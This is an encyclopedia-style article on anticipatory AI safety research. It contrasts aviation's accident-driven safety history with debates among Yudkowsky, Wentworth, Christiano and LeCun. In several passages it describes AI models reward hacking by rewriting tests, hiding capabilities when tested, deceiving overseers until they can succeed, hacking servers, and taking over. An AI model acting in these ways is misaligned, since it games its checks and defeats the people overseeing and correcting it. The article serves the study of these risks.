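# Anticipatory safety research for AI systems that do not yet exist

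## Learning from accidents, and research that has to come before them

Anticipatory safety research studies protective methods for a capability or system that nobody has built yet. In artificial intelligence (AI), it covers how to test, supervise and correct systems more capable than today's, in the hope that the methods will be ready when those systems arrive. Universities, non-profit institutes and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) do much of this work. Researchers disagree about when to do it. Some want to start long before the capability appears, some expect safety to come from building and using systems, and some would save most of the effort until the system is close.

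Much other engineering instead became safe through tombstone learning, which means improving safety mainly by investigating fatal accidents and then changing designs or rules. Commercial aviation is the usual example. Origins, a history site at Ohio State University, repeats an old nickname for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The nickname, the "tombstone agency", implies that the FAA acts only after people have died. The history of the device that warns airline pilots of an impending midair collision shows how much of the nickname is fair.

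### From the Grand Canyon to Cerritos

On 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both crews were flying under visual flight rules, which make pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. According to the FAA's history, US air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but little had been done to reduce the risk of such collisions. The FAA case study *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident a major factor in the agency's creation in 1958 and in the changes to air traffic control that followed. Meanwhile, the airlines began looking for a cockpit device that would work without help from the ground.

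The difficulty was locating the other aircraft. Early designs required every aircraft to carry the same special equipment, so the first buyers would have gained almost nothing. The FAA did not start its own development until 1971. Over the next four years it tried three such systems and found that they protected aircraft well in some airspace but had severe limitations in dense traffic.

A more practical system, first demonstrated in 1974, used the transponders that airliners and most private aircraft already carried. A transponder is a radio that answers radar pulses from the ground with an identifying code and, in better models, the aircraft's altitude. Another aircraft can send its own pulses and use the replies. The delay of each reply gives the distance, the message gives the altitude, and the change in distance between replies gives the time left before the two aircraft meet. Only the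 aircraft sending the pulses needs new equipment. Radio interference remained a problem wherever many aircraft would be sending pulses at once, and in June 1981 the FAA settled on an improved version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS II, the model that airliners later had to carry, shows the pilot nearby traffic and then, typically less than 25 seconds before a possible collision, instructs the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that the pilots do not both climb.

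In November 1981 Piedmont Airlines began flying early TCAS equipment on two Boeing 727s in scheduled service, with the displays hidden from the crews while engineers recorded the output. A prototype had therefore flown on airliners nearly five years before the accident that brought the mandate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates accidents, had been recommending an airborne system since 1969. In December 1979 the Washington Monthly complained that there was still no system, even after a fatal collision between a Boeing 727 and a private plane over San Diego the year before. It partly blamed a quarrel between pilots, who wanted the warning in the cockpit, and controllers, who wanted it on the ground.

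On 31 August 1986, an Aeromexico DC-9 descending towards Los Angeles collided with a small Piper over the suburb of Cerritos. Eighty-two people died, 15 of them on the ground. The Piper's pilot had entered controlled airspace without clearance, his transponder did not report altitude, and the controller never noticed him. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1987) concluded that a collision-avoidance system (TCAS) on the DC-9, together with an altitude-reporting transponder on the Piper, would have prevented the accident.

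The policy changed within three weeks. *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that FAA head Donald Engen now considered the technology ready and would require it on large passenger jets. "We're going to force the issue," he told reporters. Until then, the agency had spent more than $50 million on research but relied on manufacturers and airlines to bring a product into use voluntarily. An unnamed official told the newspaper that the voluntary effort had made no progress.

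Congress then required TCAS II on every civil passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, in the Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act, which the President signed on 30 December 1987. The FAA's implementing rule of January 1989 set a deadline of 30 December 1991. Airlines objected to the pace, and in *Public Law 101-236* (1989) Congress allowed the FAA to extend the deadline by up to two years and told it to run a one-year evaluation of the equipment in service. The deadline for full compliance became 30 December 1993, thirty-seven years after the Grand Canyon collision, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (1994).

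Technical limits explain at least part of the delay. NASA describes two decades of concepts and tests for which the technology of the time was not good enough, and dates a commercially workable system to the 1980s. The critic James Pope told the FAA that an earlier system had been ready all along and that 770 people had died because of the wait for TCAS. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, investigated his allegations twice and found no basis for them. TCAS was still unfinished when the two aircraft collided over Cerritos. Crews did not see its displays in airline service until March 1987, and engineers were still correcting its logic two years after that. The accident increased the willingness to make airlines buy TCAS, although the equipment was the same in mid-September 1986 as it had been in mid-August.

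The FAA had also required another cockpit device only after a fatal crash, though with less delay. In 1973 the NTSB repeated its call for an alarm to warn pilots when they are flying too low. According to the Washington Monthly, the FAA replied that the system was not yet perfected, would cost $11,000 per aircraft and needed further study. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, and 92 people died. Two weeks later the FAA adopted a rule requiring the alarm.

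In *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents*, Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues (2006) reviewed 137 events from 1988 to 2003 and identified 14 "milestone" accidents that had led to significant changes in policy, regulation or technology. All 14 involved deaths, though sometimes only a few, and they judged the changes reactive. The study is weaker evidence for tombstone learning than it looks, because they selected accidents that had led to changes, on the advice of six experts. Their method could not detect safety improvements that no accident had prompted.

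### Why the rules wait for deaths

Part of the explanation is the way US agencies weigh costs and benefits. Executive Order 12291 of February 1981 told them not to regulate, so far as the law allowed, unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. In *Harsh Truth* (July 2012), William Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, described how this affected aviation. The regulator points to a record of fatalities, argues that the new rule would prevent similar ones, and may count a benefit of about $6.4 million for each life it expects to save. A measure that costs the industry $100 million therefore has to save about 16 lives. No major US airline had had an accident in over a decade, so there were few recent deaths to cite, and Voss thought that even commonsense changes to training could no longer be justified this way. He had told a reporter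 that improving safety through regulation "can't be done without further loss of life".

The FAA's rule *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) put the cost of TCAS to the large airlines at about $563 million over 15 years, in discounted 1987 dollars. To estimate the benefit, the FAA needed to know how many collisions would happen without TCAS. It started from the two in the recent past and applied a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number is two, the chance of two or more is 1 − 3e⁻², or about 60 percent, which matches the FAA's figure. For the upper end, the FAA used seven collisions, with a 95 percent chance that the true number would be no higher. Preventing two collisions was worth $207 million, five $517 million, six $621 million and seven $724 million. TCAS would therefore pay for itself only if it prevented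 at least six collisions, three times the number in the recent past.

The method necessarily depends on past deaths. If the figure were zero instead of two, the expected number of collisions would be zero, and so would the calculated benefit, no matter how good the device was or how real the danger.

The rule might well have failed on these figures. The FAA wrote that Congress had already decided the matter, regardless of the calculation. It also argued that each major collision damages public confidence in flying, a harm it had not managed to quantify. Voss's claim is therefore a little too strong, because legislators can set the test aside. They did so in 1987, but only after the Cerritos collision.

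### Hazards that aviation finds before a crash

A good deal of ordinary engineering also guards against accidents before they happen, which the tombstone picture leaves out. Before an airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that the structure withstands one and a half times the highest load expected in service, and that a full cabin can be evacuated in 90 seconds through half of the exits.

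The development of TCAS included anticipatory work. One worry was that pulses from thousands of units would overwhelm controllers' ground radar. No such fleet existed in the early 1980s, so engineers derived transmission limits from basic physics, and a specialist centre then simulated the traffic and radar stations predicted for 1995. The simulated TCAS units stayed within the designers' 2 percent limit on interference. Similar testing has continued since. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran a later version of the collision-avoidance logic through simulated encounters that the FAA had generated to push it to its performance limits.

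In 1997, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed a standing organisation, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which began by analysing past accidents and moved on to data from routine flights. Aircraft record their speed, height and control settings throughout each flight, and pilots file confidential reports on their own mistakes. Analysts can search thousands of uneventful landings for approaches that were too fast or too steep, and the members then agree on changes to training or equipment before such an approach ends in a crash. Participation is largely voluntary. Voss credits voluntary programmes such as flight data monitoring with great success in reducing accidents, although he does not separate their effect from that of better aircraft. He also saw a weakness in relying on voluntary programmes, because an airline that pays for all of them may have to compete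 with one that pays for none.

In the 1987 act, Congress also relied on precursors, citing the number of near midair collisions as its reason for further measures. But a warning without deaths can also go unheeded. In June 1972, the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario, and cut most of the pilot's controls, though he landed safely. The NTSB identified the faulty latch and asked for a mandatory fix. According to the Washington Monthly, the FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise instead. In March 1974, the same fault brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 outside Paris with 346 people aboard.

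All of these methods, including the tests and simulations as well as the accident inquiries, depend on something that already exists or has already happened. The wing in the test rig has been built, the flights have taken place, and even the simulation of 1995 traffic used transponders whose behaviour engineers had already measured.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, which differ from aircraft in that nobody designs their behaviour part by part. A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random, so at first its output is gibberish. To train it, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and the training procedure adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise the probability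 of the fragment that actually came next. (Formally, the procedure reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true continuation.) After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

A model in this state continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests.

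Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what its designers and users intend. It is separate from capability, since a system can be very good at the wrong thing. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a model earns its score when a program passes a set of tests. It can repair the program, rewrite the tests, or have the program print the expected answers without computing anything. All three earn full marks, and training strengthens whichever the model happened to try. Developers cannot read the model's billions of numbers to see which habit it has acquired, so they have to find out by experiment.

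An engineer can usually catch the trick in a coding exercise by reading the code. Anticipatory research concerns later systems whose work people may be unable to check, or that might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

### A gap with no system on the far side

A translational gap is the delay or loss between a research result and its use in practice. In medicine, the gap usually comes after testing. A trial shows that a drug helps patients, but years pass before most doctors prescribe it. Similarly, TCAS had airline trials in 1981 but did not become compulsory until a decade later. People may die because of the delay, but those who want to end it can point to results from real patients or aircraft.

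Researchers cannot test a safeguard for a future AI system on the system itself, because it does not exist yet. In the meantime, they can run stand-in experiments, which put an existing model in a situation arranged to resemble the one they expect later. This affects the evidence, the people who do the work and the companies that would have to use it.

The engineers who simulated the airspace of 1995 were extrapolating too, but they had the physics of radio and a forecast of traffic, and the new fleet would differ from the old mainly in size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how one generation of language models differs from the next. A safeguard that works on a present model may fail on a more capable one, or guard against a fault that the later model does not have. The value of a stand-in experiment depends on whether its result carries over to the later model, which the experiment alone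 cannot establish.

Accidents may also motivate researchers, though this effect is harder to measure. People working on aircraft collision avoidance knew about the midair collisions over the Grand Canyon and San Diego, and they had a running count of near misses. By July 1987, the NTSB was investigating three more midair collisions since Cerritos, which had together killed twenty people. Researchers working on a failure that has never happened have no such reminders, and they may never learn whether their work prevented anything, since success would look much like a false alarm.

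Getting a safeguard adopted is also difficult. Airlines did not install TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, until the law made them, even though nobody disputed the hazard, a prototype had flown on airliners, and an official investigator had asked for such a system for 17 years. An AI safeguard would lack most of these advantages. An accident is not always necessary, since protection has sometimes come before the harm in other fields, including nuclear power and cryptography. But a frontier developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard against a fault that no existing model has shown is in a worse position than the airlines were in 1985. It has no past losses to include in the calculation, and its competitors may decide to do without the safeguard.

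## The case for research before the capability exists

An airline that put off buying TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, risked a crash, but investigators could still find the cause afterwards and regulators could still order a repair. People who want AI safety research done early doubt that a sufficiently capable AI system would leave anyone that opportunity. Their argument starts from three premises:

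1. Some failures of a very capable system would be irreversible. If such a system took control away from people, nobody could withdraw it and release a corrected version.
2. Some of the faults behind those failures would stay hidden from the people testing the system.
3. Engineers mostly make things safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and repairing it. This works only if they notice the fault and survive it.

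If a failure is both hidden and irreversible, engineers can't rely on building a system, observing the failure and repairing it, so the protective method has to exist already. The same failure must have both properties, because engineers can repair a hidden fault late if its effects are survivable, and ordinary testing can prevent an irreversible failure that gives clear warning. The argument also assumes, without support from its premises, that advance research can find a method that works.

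### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the argument from irreversibility to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that people would, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they built. Much of their case rests on the claim that safeguards must work the first time a system exists that could kill or permanently overpower everyone, because nobody would get a second try.

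Yudkowsky defends this claim at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He answers the usual objections one by one with historical cases.

Developers may not be able to patch an AI system after release, because a fault can disable the means of repair. This happened to Viking 1, a Mars lander that NASA had designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Repairing an AI system depends on people's ability to notice a problem, shut the system down and retrain it. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that a system trained to avoid penalties would have a reason to interfere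 with that ability.

Developers can also test their ideas on weaker systems first, but those tests can miss failures that appear only in real use. NASA did the equivalent with Mars Observer, and its engineers understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model. They lost the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a valve that leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour during eleven months in zero gravity, so the engine exploded when restarted. No ground test had reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between test and use is much wider for AI, because "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence".

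In response to the hope that progress will be gradual, he cites the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. The German army took time to cross the Ardennes forest in 1940, and France fought many separate battles, but it could not rebuild its defences between them.

These cases show that a project can fail despite patches, tests and gradual change. They do not show how likely AI is to fail in the same way, as several researchers pointed out in the discussion below the essay. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, and he denies ever proposing to get everything right from theory alone. The disagreement is about whether people would learn enough. One critic suggested that each new level of capability carries some probability of irreversible catastrophe, which depends on how well people used the previous level to prepare. Suppose ten generations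 of AI each carry a 2 percent risk. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. If work on the earlier systems halved each risk, the chance would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Every generation in this example is a critical attempt, but experiments on weaker systems still nearly halve the total risk.

The premise also requires that a misaligned system could win. A Lawfare review of the book lists this as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. In his Hinton Lectures of 2026, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built as fast and as easily as they could. He added that such figures are not based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events.

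Even if the premise is true, it may support restraint more than research. Yudkowsky compares building a safe superintelligence with asking aerospace engineers for a contagious virus that stops ageing. Good engineers would refuse, because science has no adequate theory of what the finished virus would look like. He thinks nobody with similar judgement would try to build a superintelligence with methods like today's.

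### How testing can miss a fault

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the second premise its fullest treatment in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He writes that "in worlds where AI alignment can be handled by iterative design, we probably survive," and concludes that most of the danger lies in cases where iteration fails, so research should concentrate on those. He then describes several ways iteration could fail, most of them familiar from ordinary life.

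Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can either fix the errors or stop the program from reporting them, and the dashboard looks the same either way. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings as the score, has the same flaw. It fixes some of the faults that raters notice, but it also rewards any behaviour they wrongly approve of, so the faults that remain are disproportionately the ones people overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't very capable and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

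In other cases nobody thinks to look for the danger. Wentworth imagines asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, and its owner shares the plans online without asking whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing whether the generator works would not prompt anyone to ask. Having an AI suggest what to ask is not enough either. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not tell whether an adviser's warning about it was right, and to check he would have to mix explosives on the adviser's instructions.

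A harm may also take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the damage to people showed up only after decades of large-scale use. Finally, some goals are hard to measure. Police can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and trial and error based on that number will not distinguish the two. Wentworth takes this point from Christiano and considers it the most fundamental, because working out what people want is itself part of alignment.

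Later experience partly supports Wentworth. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the Hinton Lectures for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises Christiano as saying that models trained for high scores increasingly cheat, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. But researchers did catch these models cheating, so the training had not completely hidden the fault. Wentworth's stronger prediction, that a catastrophic error could arrive with no warning signs, remains a conjecture about later systems. Governments also eventually banned leaded petrol, so a slow harm can sometimes be corrected late. To argue that such a harm could become irreversible, Wentworth has to add that it might weaken people's ability to respond, for instance by making them less intelligent, and he does not present this as especially likely.

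### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

One of the ways Wentworth lists for iteration to fail depends on a sudden jump in capability. If a system abruptly became far more powerful than its predecessor, its designers would have to get it right the first time. He does not count this among the most robust ways for iteration to fail, and his other examples don't require a sudden jump. Raters overlook mistakes in weak models too, and lead poisoning would have taken decades to detect however slowly engines improved.

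Irreversibility does not require a sudden jump either, as the fall of France illustrates, but gradual progress can make it less of a threat. A commenter on *the problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, guessed that takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before any were clearly superintelligent. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful model that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere. It takes the possibility seriously but still argues that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

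If a model is deliberately deceptive, a small increase in capability could produce a large and sudden change in its behaviour. Yudkowsky observes that lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. A dishonest borrower would repay the ten dollars and wait for the larger loan. Similarly, a model with aims of its own might behave well in every generation until it judged that it could succeed. This argument assumes that weaker models judge their chances correctly. If one acted too early and failed, people would have some warning before a more capable model succeeded.

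### Danger before release

Even a developer that plans to learn from public use may face danger before release, because a dangerous model exists as soon as training produces it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes how such a model might cause harm before release. A developer may create one by accident and discover the danger only in its own tests, or create one on purpose to study it. Someone may then steal the model or release it unintentionally, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

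This argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capability, but it does mean that some protective methods, including security against theft and ways of containing a model during tests, have to be ready before training rather than before release. The LLaMA case is good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model's files, but it does not show how often that would happen with a model the developer knew to be dangerous.

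Janků also points out that some faults appear only in use. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after its release, and people found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day. Developers therefore cannot rely on internal testing to find every fault before release. Janků recommends that governments define which systems are too risky to develop and demand safety guarantees before development begins. A developer could honestly give such a guarantee only if someone had already worked out how to establish it.

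### What researchers can do without the system

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ARC, which Christiano founded in 2021, has a reputation among AI safety organisations for unusually abstract work. The non-profit describes its mission as aligning "future machine learning systems" with human interests. On its website, ARC says it expects present techniques to cause severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. It is working on the problem before those larger systems exist because it hopes to find methods that would apply at any scale to neural networks, the kind of program behind language models.

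One problem in anticipatory safety research is how to estimate the probability that a model will do something catastrophic when the event is too rare to turn up in tests. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a model M turns an input x into an output M(x), and a detector C gives that output a 1 if it is catastrophic and a 0 if it is not. The probability of catastrophe is then the average of C(M(x)) over inputs drawn from some distribution D. A developer who could calculate this average could search for the inputs that raise it and train the model to lower it.

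A developer can estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe by running it on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes. But if one input in a trillion causes a catastrophe, the developer needs about a trillion runs to expect to see one. A model that misbehaves that rarely would pass any practical test of this kind.

Knowing how the system works inside can make it much easier to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the detector outputs 1 exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million. Real networks have far more complicated structure, and ARC does not expect people to understand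 it. It wants an algorithm that takes a formal explanation of a network, possibly as long as the network itself, and uses it to calculate the estimate.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling. With n random inputs, the expected squared error of a sampled average is the variance of the output divided by n. The principle holds that every network has a reasonably short explanation from which an algorithm could achieve that accuracy in about the same computing time. (The formal version asks for good answers to a whole range of questions about the network. Otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.)

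The algorithm must also reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose it has an explanation that suggests an average output of zero, but it tries a hundred inputs and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. ARC's algorithm would count only those hundred inputs as 1 and keep its estimate for all the others at zero until an explanation justified changing it. ARC calls this kind of reasoning "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of it.

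The intuition behind the conjecture is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit will output 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, since the typical sampling error would then be half a percentage point. ARC argues that something in the circuit must account for the gap, perhaps one input that feeds several parts, and that an explanation could identify it. ARC also hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling in every case would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

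The results so far come from networks far simpler than a frontier model. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals beat plain sampling in earlier work, after which the team moved to simpler networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a basic type of network without running it, and does so more accurately than sampling when the network is wide. But these networks are untrained, with random settings. ARC compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with training still to be addressed. Christiano told a reader of *Returning to ARC* that the team cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Separately, a model cleverer than the detector might fool it.

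Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wants a backup for that case. Overall, he thinks ARC's work might reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

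Those figures bear on Wentworth's advice to concentrate on the cases where iteration fails. Most of the risk may lie there, but the value of research also depends on how much of that risk it could remove. Suppose iteration fails in 30 percent of possible futures, always with disaster, and works in the other 70 percent, with disaster in a tenth of them. The first group contributes 30 percentage points of risk and the second 7. Removing a hundredth of the larger risk would reduce the total by 0.3 points, while removing a tenth of the smaller one would reduce it by 0.7. Christiano acknowledges a version of this problem. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that people will lose control anyway by applying them badly, and he calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC.

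### The risk of solving the wrong problem

A theorist who cannot examine the system may spend years on a problem that the system turns out not to have. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), another reply to Wentworth, gives a general reason to expect this. Each step of an argument about the real world introduces small errors, and without observations to correct them, a long enough chain of reasoning becomes worthless. If each step had a 95 percent chance of being right, for instance, the chance that all the steps of a twenty-step argument were right would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

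Christiano replies that future AI systems are less mysterious than they sound. In 2016 he guessed that powerful AI might consist of a large neural network with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, trained by reinforcement learning. He thinks this describes the systems of 2026 well, and he expects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past decade. He also does not expect to learn much by waiting to see how present methods fail. The same behaviour that leads a model to hack a company for reward could, without any conceptual surprise, lead a more capable one to attack a government.

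He also doubts that people could do the thinking later. If existing methods broke down, a delay in development would probably give people months or years, and they would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI systems would help, but their conceptual work might be shallow or hard to check, and some research steps have to be done in order, however many assistants are available. He writes that "we could do a lot of that thinking in advance."

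The 2016 forecast is weaker support than it seems, because Christiano is grading his own prediction and because someone can foresee the general form of a technology without foreseeing which safeguards it will need. He now says the 2016 essay overemphasized inventing new methods and underemphasized scientific understanding, which he thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work. The objection about safeguards applies less to ARC than to a purely speculative project, because ARC can test its ideas on existing networks. If ARC's approach is wrong, Christiano thinks there is a good chance the team will find out within 6 to 12 months.

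One reader of the essay raised a version of the objection that may remain even with better theory. A complete account of a network's calculations would not settle which outputs should count as failures, because that depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances. Christiano told another reader that his approach is to have the algorithm estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should rise when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could also hide the attempt from the investigators. One way around this would be to ask what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks an answer would provide most of what is needed for alignment, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

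## The case for learning safety by building and using systems

ARC's theorists hope to find methods that will work on networks nobody has trained yet. Many engineers doubt that anyone can do this, because much of a machine's safety depends on details that people discover only by building it. They think research that starts too early mostly produces safeguards for machines that no one ends up building.

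### LeCun's turbojet

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He said that people like Yudkowsky imagine someone switching on a superintelligent system, getting it slightly wrong and immediately losing control. LeCun compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and sending it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to do. He argued that airliners became safe through decades of careful adjustment, and that although anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, designing a reliable one takes expertise.

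That last point is the most important to the argument, because engineers can list possible failures without knowing how to design a system that avoids them. An engineer in 1900 who wanted to prevent cracked blades in jet engines would have needed to know the alloy, the temperature and the speed of rotation, all of which came out of later design work. LeCun thinks AI is in the same position. He said engineers haven't begun to solve the safety problem because they don't yet have a good design for a superintelligent system.

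TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind modern air safety. LeCun's comparison also relies on developers being able to test the aircraft before passengers board. Yudkowsky would agree that they should test first, but he doubts that any safe test can reproduce the conditions that matter.

LeCun does not keep strictly to his own argument. In the same interview he said he had thought about safety for years, and he sketched a safeguard for a machine that nobody had built. Engineers would hard-wire certain objectives so that the system could not produce an output that violates them.

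LeCun gives a better idea of the machine he has in mind in *Learning Abstractions*, a later conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). They discuss systems with a "world model", which predicts the state of the world at time t + 1 from its state at time t and a possible action. Given a goal, such a system could search for actions that achieve it. They hardly mention safety, but LeCun's guardrails would fit naturally as constraints on this search. The system would choose the most efficient sequence of actions whose predicted results break no rule. The guardrails could still fail if the predictions were wrong or the rules were inadequate.

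In 2016 Yann LeCun wrote on Facebook, in a post he labelled as not really serious, that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, agreed in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that any danger was probably decades away. But he thought LeCun was arguing against a malevolent machine that nobody feared, and said the concern was that a system could cause harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that when a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values.

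If a system runs a factory and its objective counts only output and cost, its best plan is to turn off the smoke filters, because filtering costs money. Leaving pollution off a long list of things the objective should count is a much easier mistake to make than leaving the brakes off a car. LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is somewhat like designing laws and less difficult than people have claimed. But legislators regularly amend laws after someone finds a loophole, so his comparison suggests that guardrails would also need trial and error.

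LeCun, who now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, still believes that AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs before it matches the intelligence of animals and people. If he is right, lessons from today's language models, whether from research or use, may not apply to machines that reach that level. In 2023, TIME described him as believing that language models would soon hit a dead end, but that prediction looks less secure now. In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that the first ChatGPT model could barely hold a conversation and that models now write complicated software (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*). A language model has also hacked into a company's servers without any of LeCun's breakthroughs, so a system evidently doesn't have to meet his definition of intelligence to need safeguards.

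### The Wright brothers and their wind tunnel

People who favour trial and error often cite the Wright brothers, because the published theory misled them. To design a wing, the brothers used a standard formula:

lift = k × S × V² × C

Here S is the area of the wing, V is the airspeed, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wrights took C from tables published by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The constant k relates the speed of the air to its pressure.

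The gliders the Wright brothers flew in 1900 and 1901 produced far less lift than the formula predicted. Much of the error lay in the formula's coefficient, k. The accepted value was 0.005, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. The Wrights measured it at about 0.0033, which cuts the predicted lift by about a third. Lilienthal's tables were also a poor guide to wings shaped differently from his. Even careful reasoning from the published numbers could have led the brothers to build a bad wing.

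But the Wrights learned this through research they did before powered flight. In late 1901 they built a wind tunnel in Dayton, Ohio, and measured the forces on scores of miniature wings. They sometimes flew their gliders as kites while standing on the ground, and when they went up themselves they stayed fairly low over soft sand. They spent years on gliders before they added an engine, and made their first powered flight in December 1903. Their work on steering was safety research, since Lilienthal had died in 1896 after losing control of a glider. Samuel Langley, a better-funded rival, put power before control, and his machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

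The Wrights' example therefore counts equally against relying on theory and waiting for the finished machine, since they learned most of what they needed from models and parts. They also had an advantage that AI researchers may lack, because air pushes on a small wing much as it pushes on a large one and behaves the same whether or not someone is measuring it.

The Wright brothers were cautious, but in 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration for the US Army, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died. The brothers knew that falling was dangerous, whereas early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with their bare hands because nobody had told them that radiation was harmful. Many later needed amputations.

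### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed a general theory from this kind of history in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which is predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which is coping with dangers after they appear and recovering from them. He thought modern societies relied too heavily on anticipation. Possible dangers are endless and most never materialise, so a society that guards against each of them in advance will spend much of its money on the wrong ones. If it keeps money, knowledge and skilled people in reserve, it can respond to whatever does go wrong.

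He also objected to requiring people to show that something is safe before they try it, because people discover most dangers by trying things. He saw trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid large ones.

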